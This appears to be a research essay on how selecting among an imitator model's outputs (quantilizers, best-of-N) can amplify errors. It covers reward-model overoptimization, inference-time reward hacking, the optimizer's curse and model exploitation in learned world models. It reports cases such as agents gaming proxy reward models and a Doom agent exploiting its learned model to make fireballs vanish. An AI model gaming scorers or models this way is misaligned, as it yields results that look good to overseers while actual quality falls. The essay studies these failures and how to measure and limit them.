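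Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families worked best, but a scorer from another company may still share the imitator's mistakes, because the most capable models seem to be converging on the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as capability rises. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), top models from different companies judged the same pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a top model and an openly available one was only 0.07, so a less accurate judge could be more independent.

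A scorer and an imitator trained on the same data don't always make the same mistakes. The chess model Allie learned both to imitate moves and to predict winners from the same human games. Search using those predictions raised its performance rating against 2500-rated players from 2136 to 2528. Game results contain information about a move that its popularity doesn't, and looking ahead can reveal that a natural-looking move is a blunder.

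### Where the tendency fails

Selection will probably remove errors that make an action obviously worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that a language model can derail after producing an unfamiliar token, because it must then continue a text unlike anything in its training data. A scorer that rewards clear writing would rank the incoherent result near the bottom. It would probably also give low scores to the scrambled sentences whose probability LeBrun and colleagues' models overestimated. Much of the direct evidence that imitators overestimate the probability of non-human actions therefore concerns errors that a reasonable score would filter out. The remaining errors are the dangerous ones, and they can matter even if they are a small fraction of the total. In the earlier example, the share of errors doubled even though 80% of the errors were gibberish.

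The tendency is also weaker when demonstrations already reach the highest possible score. If a correct answer to an arithmetic problem gets full marks, and the human often answers correctly, an error can at most tie with the human's correct answers, and only if the scorer wrongly gives it full marks. A projected profit has no maximum, so an error can score higher than any demonstration. Lu and colleagues found that mathematical and logical tasks consistently gained more from checking than other tasks did.

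Some imitators also err in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the largest models' output less varied than it should be. Such a model probably overstates the probability of its usual answers and understates that of unusual ones. If the highest-scoring answers are unusual, selection would move away from the overstated actions, so the covariance between overstatement and selection would be negative.

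### How to measure the correlation

The simplest way to test whether selection favours errors is to count them before and after it. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 actions from an imitator with an error mass of 1%, so about 100 are non-human. If errors are unrelated to the score, the top 1,000 should contain about ten of them, give or take three. Finding twenty or more would be strong evidence that selection favours errors, while finding none would be strong evidence that it removes them. This test works well for illegal chess moves, because a program can recognise every error. It is much harder to apply to business plans, because people who need a quantilizer's protection usually can't spot every bad plan.

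Another test needs only the actions' scores. The engineer finds the cutoff that keeps the top-scoring 10% of the imitator's actions, then checks what share of a fresh set of human actions passes it. If only 5% pass, the imitator gives actions above the cutoff twice as much probability as the human does. The test can miss errors that replace good human actions with bad ones that have the same score, because those errors don't change the share that passes.

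LeBrun and colleagues' method gives the most detail. They measured error as the log of the overstatement ratio, which is the model's probability for a sentence divided by its true probability. To adapt this to selection, one would train an imitator on a known model's output, draw actions from the *imitator*, and compare their overstatement ratios with their scores. Drawing from the known model would leave out the non-human actions altogether. A few enormous values may dominate the average ratio, so it would be sensible to report the whole distribution as well. The main limitation is that the known model is a language model, not a person. LeBrun and colleagues warn that its output is probably less structured than real language and should be easier for a model of the same type to copy than a person's would be.

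A test for shared blind spots would compare the scorer's mistakes on the imitator's errors with its mistakes on errors from other sources, as Jin and colleagues did for their six models. For questions with fixed options, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring correlated errors on the responses that an optimised model can reach. For a quantilizer, those are the imitator's highest-scoring actions, and a scorer that does well on typical drafts may do much worse on them.

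## How fast does the damage grow as selection gets stricter?

The examples so far have mostly kept the top tenth of the imitator's actions. An engineer who wants better actions might keep only the top thousandth, or compare a thousand candidates instead of ten. How much harm this adds depends on how high the imitator's errors score. It can add none, or the harm can grow in proportion to 1/q until only errors are left.

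### Errors that always score highest

The table shows how often each rule picks a non-human action, assuming the imitator has an error mass of 0.1% and every non-human action outscores every human one.

| Selection strength (1/q or N) | Quantilizer | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The quantilizer picks an error with probability ε/q, which reaches 100% when q equals the error mass ε. Best-of-N picks an error unless all N candidates are human, so its probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. While Nε is small, this is very close to Nε, which matches the quantilizer at q = 1/N. At N = 1,000, a batch contains one error on average, but 37% of batches contain none and 26% contain two or more. The extra errors in those batches do no further harm because best-of-N selects only one candidate.

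Best-of-N can also pick lower-ranked actions than a quantilizer can. With N = 1,000, it makes actions at the very top 1,000 times as likely as they are under the imitator, but those at the edge of the top thousandth only 368 times as likely. A 0.001-quantilizer makes every action in the top thousandth 1,000 times as likely and never picks any others.

The formula for picking errors also applies to finding good answers. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, if a model produces an optimal answer with probability p, then N candidates all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. So if an engineer raises N to a thousand to find a brilliant plan that the imitator writes once in a thousand drafts, the candidates are just as likely to include an equally rare blunder. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring candidate, even if that is the blunder.

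These figures assume the same error mass in every situation. Suppose instead that the imitator is perfect in 99% of situations and has an error mass of 10% in the rest, so the average is still 0.1%. A 0.1-quantilizer still picks errors 1% of the time, but stricter selection doesn't increase that rate, because errors already make up the whole selection in the bad situations and never appear in the others.

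### Errors that only sometimes score highest

Real errors are unlikely to outscore everything a human does, so the table covers milder cases. In these cases, human scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error mass is still 0.1%. The table gives the share of errors among the actions a quantilizer picks.

| Scores of the errors | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
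|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human scores | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.39% | 0.92% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.26% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 29% |
| Always highest | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Errors with a higher average look worse at first, but errors with a wider spread overtake them well before selection reaches the top thousandth. This is due to the shape of the bell curve, where the chance that a human action scores above a high cutoff t is roughly e^(−t²/2), which is about q.

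- If errors have a spread of s, their chance of passing the cutoff is roughly e^(−t²/2s²), which is q^(1/s²). Dividing by q, selection multiplies their share by roughly (1/q)^(1−1/s²). With s = 2 the exponent is 0.75, so making q ten times smaller should multiply the share by up to 5.6. In the table it rises nearly fivefold each time, because the approximation leaves out some slowly changing factors.
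- If errors have a mean of m and the same spread as human actions, selection multiplies their share by roughly e^(mt − m²/2). The cutoff t grows only as the square root of 2 ln(1/q), so this rises without limit but more slowly than any power of 1/q. In the table, each tenfold tightening raises the share by a smaller factor than the last: 2.4, then 2.0, then 1.8.

If errors have a *narrower* spread than human actions, strict enough selection removes them whatever their average. In all these cases, the choice of selection rule makes little difference. For example, when errors have a spread of 2, best-of-N picks them about a tenth less often than a quantilizer of the same strength, as long as errors are still a small share of the selected actions.

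Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion about right and wrong answers to a question. If scores follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. They estimate that wrong answers catch up at about N = exp(A²/2B²), where A is the gap between the two averages and B the gap between the two standard deviations. This N is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers score one standard deviation higher on average, wrong answers catch up at about 7 candidates when their spread is 1.5 times as wide, and at about 3,000 when it is 1.25 times as wide.

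### A ceiling on overstated human actions

For actions that the human sometimes takes, selection raises the mean overstatement ratio by Cov(r, s)/q, where s is the fraction of an action's probability that the quantilizer keeps. This covariance formula gives a limit on the increase that holds however scores and errors are related.

1. A covariance is never more than the product of the two standard deviations, so Cov(r, s) ≤ sd(r) · sd(s), with both taken over the imitator's draws.
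2. Since s lies between 0 and 1 and averages q, its standard deviation is at most √(q(1 − q)).
3. Dividing by q, the rise in the mean overstatement ratio is at most sd(r) · √((1 − q)/q).

Making q ten times smaller therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 3.2. The bakery's imitator that tripled the probability of the five new shops had an sd(r) of 0.35. At q = 10%, the ceiling is 1.04, and the actual rise was 0.52. At q = 3%, the quantilizer picks the five shops every time, and the rise is 1.96, just below the ceiling of 1.97. Stricter selection changes nothing after that. So the damage can grow in proportion to 1/q only while it stays below the ceiling, which grows more slowly.

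The ceiling does not protect against non-human actions, because even one makes sd(r) infinite. It also limits only overstatement, not harm, which depends on what the overstated actions do.

### Choosing q

If stricter selection brings both better human actions and more errors, an intermediate value of q may be best. Suppose the imitator makes errors with probability 0.1%, errors always score highest, and human scores are again standard normal. Each human action is worth exactly its score, and each error is worth −20, including its hidden harm.

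| Fraction kept (q) | Errors among selected actions | Average value of selected human actions | Average value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.07 | 1.63 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 2.96 | −1.63 |
| 0.1% | 100% | none selected | −20 |

The best q is about 5%. Going from the top 5% to the top 1% improves the human actions by 0.63, but adds 8 percentage points of errors, each with a harm of 20. Doubling either the error mass or the harm per error would nearly double the best q. If the errors had a mean of 0 and a spread of 2, the best q would be about 0.5%. If they were unrelated to the score, there would be no reason to stop making selection stricter.

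Someone choosing q probably won't know these numbers, and has good reason to err towards a larger q. In this example, keeping ten times too much (50%) loses 0.87 of value, whereas keeping ten times too little (0.5%) loses 3.3. This is because the gain from selection flattens out as q shrinks, but the harm keeps growing until errors make up the whole selection.

Huang and colleagues found a similar balance in their 2025 analysis of best-of-N, which attributes all the error to the scorer. The shortfall from not having found a good answer shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the loss from the scorer's mistakes can grow as √N times the scorer's typical error, and they construct cases where it does. The N that best balances the two is proportional to the scorer's error raised to the power −2/3, so a scorer with an eighth of the error can support about four times as many candidates.

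One could also find the best N by trial. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible curves of true quality against N into four types: steadily rising, steadily falling, rising then falling, and falling then rising. It offers an algorithm that finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Its theorem allows no other shapes, but it seems to need the extra condition that average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, quality can rise, fall and rise again as N grows. For example, suppose an answer is right if its proxy score lies between the median and the 95th percentile, or in the top thousandth, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N then picks a right answer 45% of the time at N = 1, 76% at N = 4, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N =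 1,000.

A more practical difficulty is that someone has to supply the true scores. If the harm comes from an error that the imitator makes once in ten thousand drafts, a tuning sample of a thousand drafts will probably not include it, so the curve will appear to keep rising as selection gets stricter.

### Measured curves in language models

Researchers have often plotted true quality against N. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problems. They trained a 6-billion-parameter language model on human-written solutions, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which ones reached the right answer. Accuracy on new problems rose until the verifier was choosing among about 400 solutions, then began to fall. They suggested that a wider search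 eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier.

They also let the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting differs from a quantilizer's random pick because it also uses the agreement between solutions, but the result still suggests that the single highest-scoring candidate is a worse choice than the group just below it when the batch is large.

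The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model.

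The gold score rose and then fell, following the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Larger proxies had smaller β, so their curves bent downwards later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

A curve of this kind declines slowly as N grows. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence is about log N − 1, a curve that peaks at N = 100 would not lose all its gain until N reached about 5 million. In the worst case in the first table, by contrast, errors rise from 1% of choices at N = 10 to 63% at N = 1,000.

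Recent studies show the decline can be much faster. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with a public reward model.

| Questions | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
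| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, picking the highest-scoring answer from 512 candidates gave a correct answer only a tenth as often as picking from the number of candidates that worked best. Accuracy fell much less when the selection method penalized unusual answers.

Yano and colleagues studied the scores behind such curves, using several leading reward models to score an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall. They built a rule that estimates the crossover from the scores alone and stops drawing candidates there. The rule improved accuracy on the problem sets where best-of-N had been getting worse. It treats the higher-scoring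 cluster of answers as correct, so it wouldn't help if wrong answers had the higher average.

Training the scorer on more data raises the highest gold score reached, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, N up to 8,192, and between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons (M). The highest gold score rose roughly as the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, while growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Their theory implies that the KL divergence that is safe to allow should grow in proportion to log M. Since the divergence of best-of-N is about log N, N can grow as some power of M.

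### Which error do these curves measure?

Most of these experiments were designed to study the scorer, and none of them compares the models' answers with answers from the people the models imitate, so the curves can't show how much of the decline comes from imitator error.

Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters as the source of answers, and expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. Instead, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. One explanation they offer is that a larger model represents the human demonstrations more accurately. If so, better imitation did little to reduce the damage, and the scorer probably caused most of it. But they tested only two sizes, and the gold model can give an answer a high score even if a human wouldn't write it.

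Work on the *coverage principle* comes closest to separating the imitator's mistakes from the scorer's. Chen and colleagues judge candidates by their true reward, so the scorer makes no mistakes, and best-of-N fails mainly when the model gives good answers too little probability, which they call poor coverage. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did, because KL divergence averages over all answers, while success then depends on the few answers whose probability the model understates most.

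Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021. As they trained their model for longer on the same problems, its chance of solving a problem in one attempt kept rising, but its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts soon fell. The model had become overconfident and its solutions less varied.

Coverage measures only the good answers that the imitator misses. With a perfect scorer, drawing more candidates can't make the result worse, so these experiments can't detect the harm from bad actions that the imitator makes too likely. Measuring that harm would require the reverse of coverage, which is how often an action drawn from the *imitator* is at least N times more likely under the imitator than under the human. For the bakery's prepaid subscriptions, this frequency is 1% for every N, because the imitator proposes them 1% of the time and the human adviser never would.

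Using the same score on candidates written by people would directly separate the scorer's errors from the imitator's, but this isn't practical when N is in the hundreds. A large language model could replace the people, as in LeBrun and colleagues' study. Researchers would train an imitator on the model's answers, draw N candidates from each model, pick winners with the same proxy score, and judge the winners with a gold score. If quality falls as N grows even when the candidates come from the original model, the scorer is causing the fall. Any further fall when they come from the imitator is due to imitation. Gao and colleagues' design already has the proxy and gold scorers, so it lacks only the second source of answers.

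To test the 1/q guarantee, the original model should also have a rule it never breaks, such as never recommending a certain product, and the proxy score should ignore that rule. A program can then count the imitator's violations, each of which is a non-human action. With an error mass of 0.1%, 500 questions and 100 candidates per question, researchers would expect about 48 of the 500 winners to break the rule if violations always scored highest, and probably none or one if violations were unrelated to the score. Repeating the count at several values of N would show which row of the earlier table the imitator's errors most resemble.

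## Is this the winner's curse?

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They reported that since 1950 investments in the Gulf had paid less than the local credit union (Thaler 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). Companies bid against each other for the same tracts, each relying on its own experts' estimate of the oil. Even if the estimates were right on average, the highest bid tended to come from the company with the most optimistic estimate. Companies therefore tended to win the tracts they had overvalued, which is called the *winner's curse*.

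The winner's curse can make the winning bid too high even when bidders underestimate the value on average. Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars worth $8. Their average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

It is less clear whether the oil companies lost money. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another study, using different assumptions, found profits, but also found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler counts both a loss and a smaller profit than expected as versions of the winner's curse.

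### The same curse without an auction

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker with no rivals has the same problem. Suppose the bakery owner has an unbiased profit forecast for each plan, meaning that the forecast errors average zero. If she always picks the plan with the highest forecast, she should still expect to earn less than forecast.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen plan's error, its forecast minus its true profit, averages zero or more. The chosen plan's forecast is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true profit is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best plan's error, which averages zero.

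The disappointment is largest when the plans are equally good, because then only the errors determine which forecast is highest. Suppose there are N such plans, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest error in units of σ.

1. For any t > 0, the average of eᵗᴹ is at most N·e^(t²/2), because eᵗᴹ is no larger than the sum of the same expression over all N errors, and each term averages e^(t²/2).
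2. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to t times the average of M is no larger than the average of eᵗᴹ.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t, the average of M is at most (ln N)/t + t/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

The expected excess is therefore at most σ√(2 ln N). For N = 10, this limit is 2.15σ, and the exact figure for independent errors is 1.54σ. For N = 1,000, the limit is 3.72σ and the exact figure is 3.24σ. If the owner would earn 100 from any of the plans and forecasts are typically off by 20, the highest of ten forecasts averages 131, and the highest of a thousand averages 165.

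The disappointment is smaller when the plans differ in true value. It is 0.85σ for three equal plans and 0.54σ for three plans whose true values are one σ apart. The second figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the original paper's 0.22σ. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If the owner overestimates the price of bread in every forecast, all the plans look better, but none gains an advantage over the others.

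### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's cure is to treat each forecast as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose the plans' true profits follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of a plan's profit, given a forecast V, is

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This pulls each forecast towards the mean, so statisticians call it *shrinkage*. If m is 100 and both τ and σ are 20, w is one half. The highest forecast among ten plans then averages 144. It shrinks to 122, which is what that plan earns on average. Among a thousand plans, the highest forecast averages 192, and that plan earns 146 on average.

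If all the forecasts are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the owner's expectations without changing how the plans rank. If some forecasts are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change her choice. For example, a forecast of 150 with an error of 10 shrinks to 140, while a forecast of 170 with an error of 40 shrinks to 114, so the plan with the lower forecast is the better choice.

The correction depends on accurate inputs. If true profits have a standard deviation of 10 and the owner assumes 20, she shrinks the best of ten forecasts from 134 to 117, but the plan earns 107. Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know where to get these distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 28 and past records show that their errors have a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of true profits must be about 20.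 This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. So did a similar paper published a year later, which the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions.

### Why the tail of the error matters

The effect of very strict selection depends on how common extreme errors are. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a *light-tailed* distribution such as the bell curve, while in a *heavy-tailed* one their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

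The table shows the average true quality of selected options when the score is true quality plus an independent error. True quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both kinds of error have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.7. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Fraction kept | True quality with bell-curve errors | True quality with heavy-tailed errors |
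|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| 0.01% | 1.98 | 0.13 |

If errors follow a bell curve, a very high score most likely comes from both good quality and a lucky error, because either alone would have to be extreme. A single huge error is a much more likely explanation when errors are heavy-tailed, so the winner is probably just lucky. Among the top tenth of scores, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, so a test with mild selection would not reveal the problem.

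*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that both patterns continue to the limit when we keep only options that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the selected options returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper bound, the average true quality of the selected options grows without bound.

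Their best-known theorem concerns an agent that maximises a reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a base model. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing an enormous reward. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in ten thousand. That adds at least 100 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising the chance to one in ten thousand would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

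If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change it, so the extra reward is nearly all error. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were close to a bell curve. They also searched for texts that the same model would score too highly, and found one that would raise the average reward by about 0.02 if used 1% of the time, with a divergence of 13 nats.

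Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality shouldn't cause the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on true quality. In one of their examples, only options within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so selection can't raise average quality by more than one standard deviation, even though the errors are light-tailed.

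A later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large probability ratios more severely. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided extreme rewards become rare at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some θ above zero. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not power laws such as 1/t³. For best-of-N, the gain grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). These results limit how far the score can be inflated, but don't guarantee that true quality improves.

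They also trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. Under the KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the answers rose and then collapsed, while under the Rényi penalty they generally rose and levelled off. Raising the scores to these powers doesn't change their order, so it wouldn't affect a quantilizer or best-of-N. A quantilizer already obeys the strictest Rényi limit, because the highest-order divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and a quantilizer keeps that ratio to at most 1/q. But when the base is an imitator, this limits only the quantilizer's distance from the imitator.

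The shape of the tail can also differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found large differences across 500 prompts and adjusted the strength of selection for each one, which worked better than a fixed rule. They call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, so their experiments don't test the theorem about rare, enormous errors.

### An error in a probability is different

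The covariance formula from earlier applies to both problems. For the winner's curse, the error in the score replaces the overstatement ratio. The covariance is then almost certain to be positive, because the error is part of the score and raises the option's ranking. That is why Ben-Haim's proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. An imitator's error is in a probability, which is not part of the score, so no similar theorem guarantees that selection favours overstated plans.

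The closest parallel to the winner's curse is in sampling from the imitator, before any action is scored. *On Competitive Bidding*, a mathematical analysis that supports the three engineers' hypothesis, quotes their claim that a company tends to win what it has overvalued and lose what it has undervalued. An imitator likewise tends to draw the actions whose probability it overstates.

The consequences also differ, because selecting from an imitator can be worse than not selecting at all. With the winner's curse, when all forecasts are unbiased and equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest forecast is still the best bet. The owner is disappointed, but she would have done no better by picking at random.

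The owner may also get no warning. The imitator that proposed the five new shops too often raised the quantilizer's average hidden cost from 15 to 34.6. If every profit forecast is exactly right, it also raises the average profit, from 103 to 117. In Thaler's terms, she suffers the loss without the disappointment, because the forecasts come true and she makes more money than she would have made with the adviser's own plans. An oil company discovers its mistake when it drills, but the bakery's accounts would not reveal the imitator's.

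Shrinking the profit forecasts wouldn't help here, because they are already correct. If they were also noisy, shrinking them would remove only the harm caused by that noise.

### Would shrinking the probabilities work?

The analogous correction would be to shrink the imitator's probabilities instead of the scores. This can fix some errors. For example, if a plan appears twice in a thousand demonstrations, and similar plans usually appear about once, its true frequency is probably below two in a thousand.

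It is hard to choose what to shrink the probabilities towards. Shrinking them all towards their average would move some probability from the plans the adviser often writes to all the others, most of which he would never write. Spreading 1% of the total equally over all possible plans would create an error mass of almost 1%, much like the nearly uniform part of a language model's predictions that Hewitt and colleagues described.

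A well-chosen prior would avoid that, but even perfectly shrunk probabilities may not be enough. Suppose a hundred plans tie for the highest score. The adviser would write one of them 1% of the time and would never write the other 99, because he knows that each of those does 100 units of hidden harm. Every plan he would write is harmless. The imitator has learned everything except which of the hundred plans is his, so it gives each one a probability of 0.01%. This is the correct Bayesian average, so further shrinkage could not improve it. A 0.01-quantilizer of the adviser would always choose the harmless plan, but a 0.01-quantilizer of the imitator would choose a harmful one 99% of the time, for an expected hidden harm of 99 units.

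Shrinkage corrects the optimizer's curse because the owner only needs to know each plan's average profit, but the 1/q bound depends on more than each plan's average probability. If the hidden costs were unrelated to which plans the adviser would write, the averages would be enough, and the bound would hold on average over the imitator's uncertainty. But an adviser is worth trusting largely because he avoids harmful plans, so the plans whose probability the imitator overstates are likely to be the costly ones. Deliberately estimating each probability low would rule out the 99 harmful plans, but it would also rule out the adviser's best one.

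## How does it compare with exploiting a learned model of the world?

An optimiser can also exploit a model that predicts what will happen, rather than what a person would do. This is familiar in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to collect reward. Real trials are slow and expensive, so in *model-based* reinforcement learning the agent records what followed each of its actions and trains a *dynamics model* to predict the next state of the world from the current state and action. A planner then searches inside the model for actions that earn a high total reward, or *return*. It may find a plan that works only in the model, a problem researchers call *model exploitation*.

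### How a planner exploits a model

Suppose the bakery owner's assistant learns a dynamics model from two years of daily records, in which the ovens were never full.

1. In the records, every extra order brought in extra income. The model learns this rule, which is accurate for days like those.
2. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and adds up the predicted profits.
3. Some sequences lead far outside the records, for instance to ten times the usual number of orders. The model's predictions there are guesses, some too low and some too high.
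4. The planner drops the sequences that the model underestimates and keeps one that it overestimates.
5. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so errors build up. Once the model predicts that the bakery has sold more bread than it can bake, every later prediction starts from an impossible day.

Step 4 is the winner's curse, but a planner can also steer toward the places where the model's errors are largest. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual checks for overfitting miss this because they test the model on data like its training data, while the planner moves into areas where data is scarce. When they trained a simulated swimming robot with a single dynamics model, its predicted performance rose while its real performance fell. They got better results by training up to 20 models on the same data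 and picking one at random to predict each step, so that exploiting the errors of only one model would usually fail. This method matched the best model-free methods, which learn directly from real trials, with about a hundredth of the real data.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom, then measured the gap between its scores there and in the real game. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are.

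| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived for almost the full 2,100 steps allowed in the model, but in the real game it did no better than an agent moving at random, which lasted 210 steps. In early experiments, the agent had found a way to move that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness to the model, which made such tricks unreliable. Scores in the model fall as the temperature rises, so they don't show which temperature works best in the real game.

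### Short rollouts

A *rollout* is a run of consecutive predicted steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a limit on how far a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can fall short of its return in the model:

real return ≥ return in the model − 2R[H(H − 1)(m + 2p) + 2Hp]

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and H is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The model's error, m, is the difference between its predictions and reality on the data it learned from. The policy change, p, is the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1.

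The formula contains H² because an error can happen at any of H steps and can spoil all the steps after it. Suppose H is 100, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's error is 1% and the policy hasn't changed. The formula then guarantees only that the real return is at most 198 lower than predicted. Returns always lie between 0 and 100, so this would be true however wrong the model was.

Janner and colleagues therefore started each rollout from a real recorded state and stopped it after k steps. Their first bound for this method implied that the best k was zero, meaning the agent shouldn't use the model at all. The bound assumes that the model's error under the new policy could be as high as m + 2p, so each extra step adds that much to the bound and subtracts at most p, in the same units.

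They then measured the model's error under new policies and found that, as the policy changed, the error grew more slowly for models trained on more data. If the measured error is m′ and each reward counts d times as much as one a step earlier, another step after the first k improves their revised bound as long as dᵏp is greater than m′. With d = 0.99 (which makes H 100), a policy change p of 10% and a model error m′ of 5%, the bound keeps improving for 69 steps.

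Much shorter rollouts worked best. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and single-step rollouts alone gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. The hopping robot's predicted and real returns were also closely correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to *underestimate* real returns. Exploitation is therefore avoidable, at least when rollouts are short and real data keeps arriving. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this method, and says that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many predicted steps as real ones.

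### Penalising uncertain predictions

An agent that learns only from old records can't correct its model by trying things out. For this case, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

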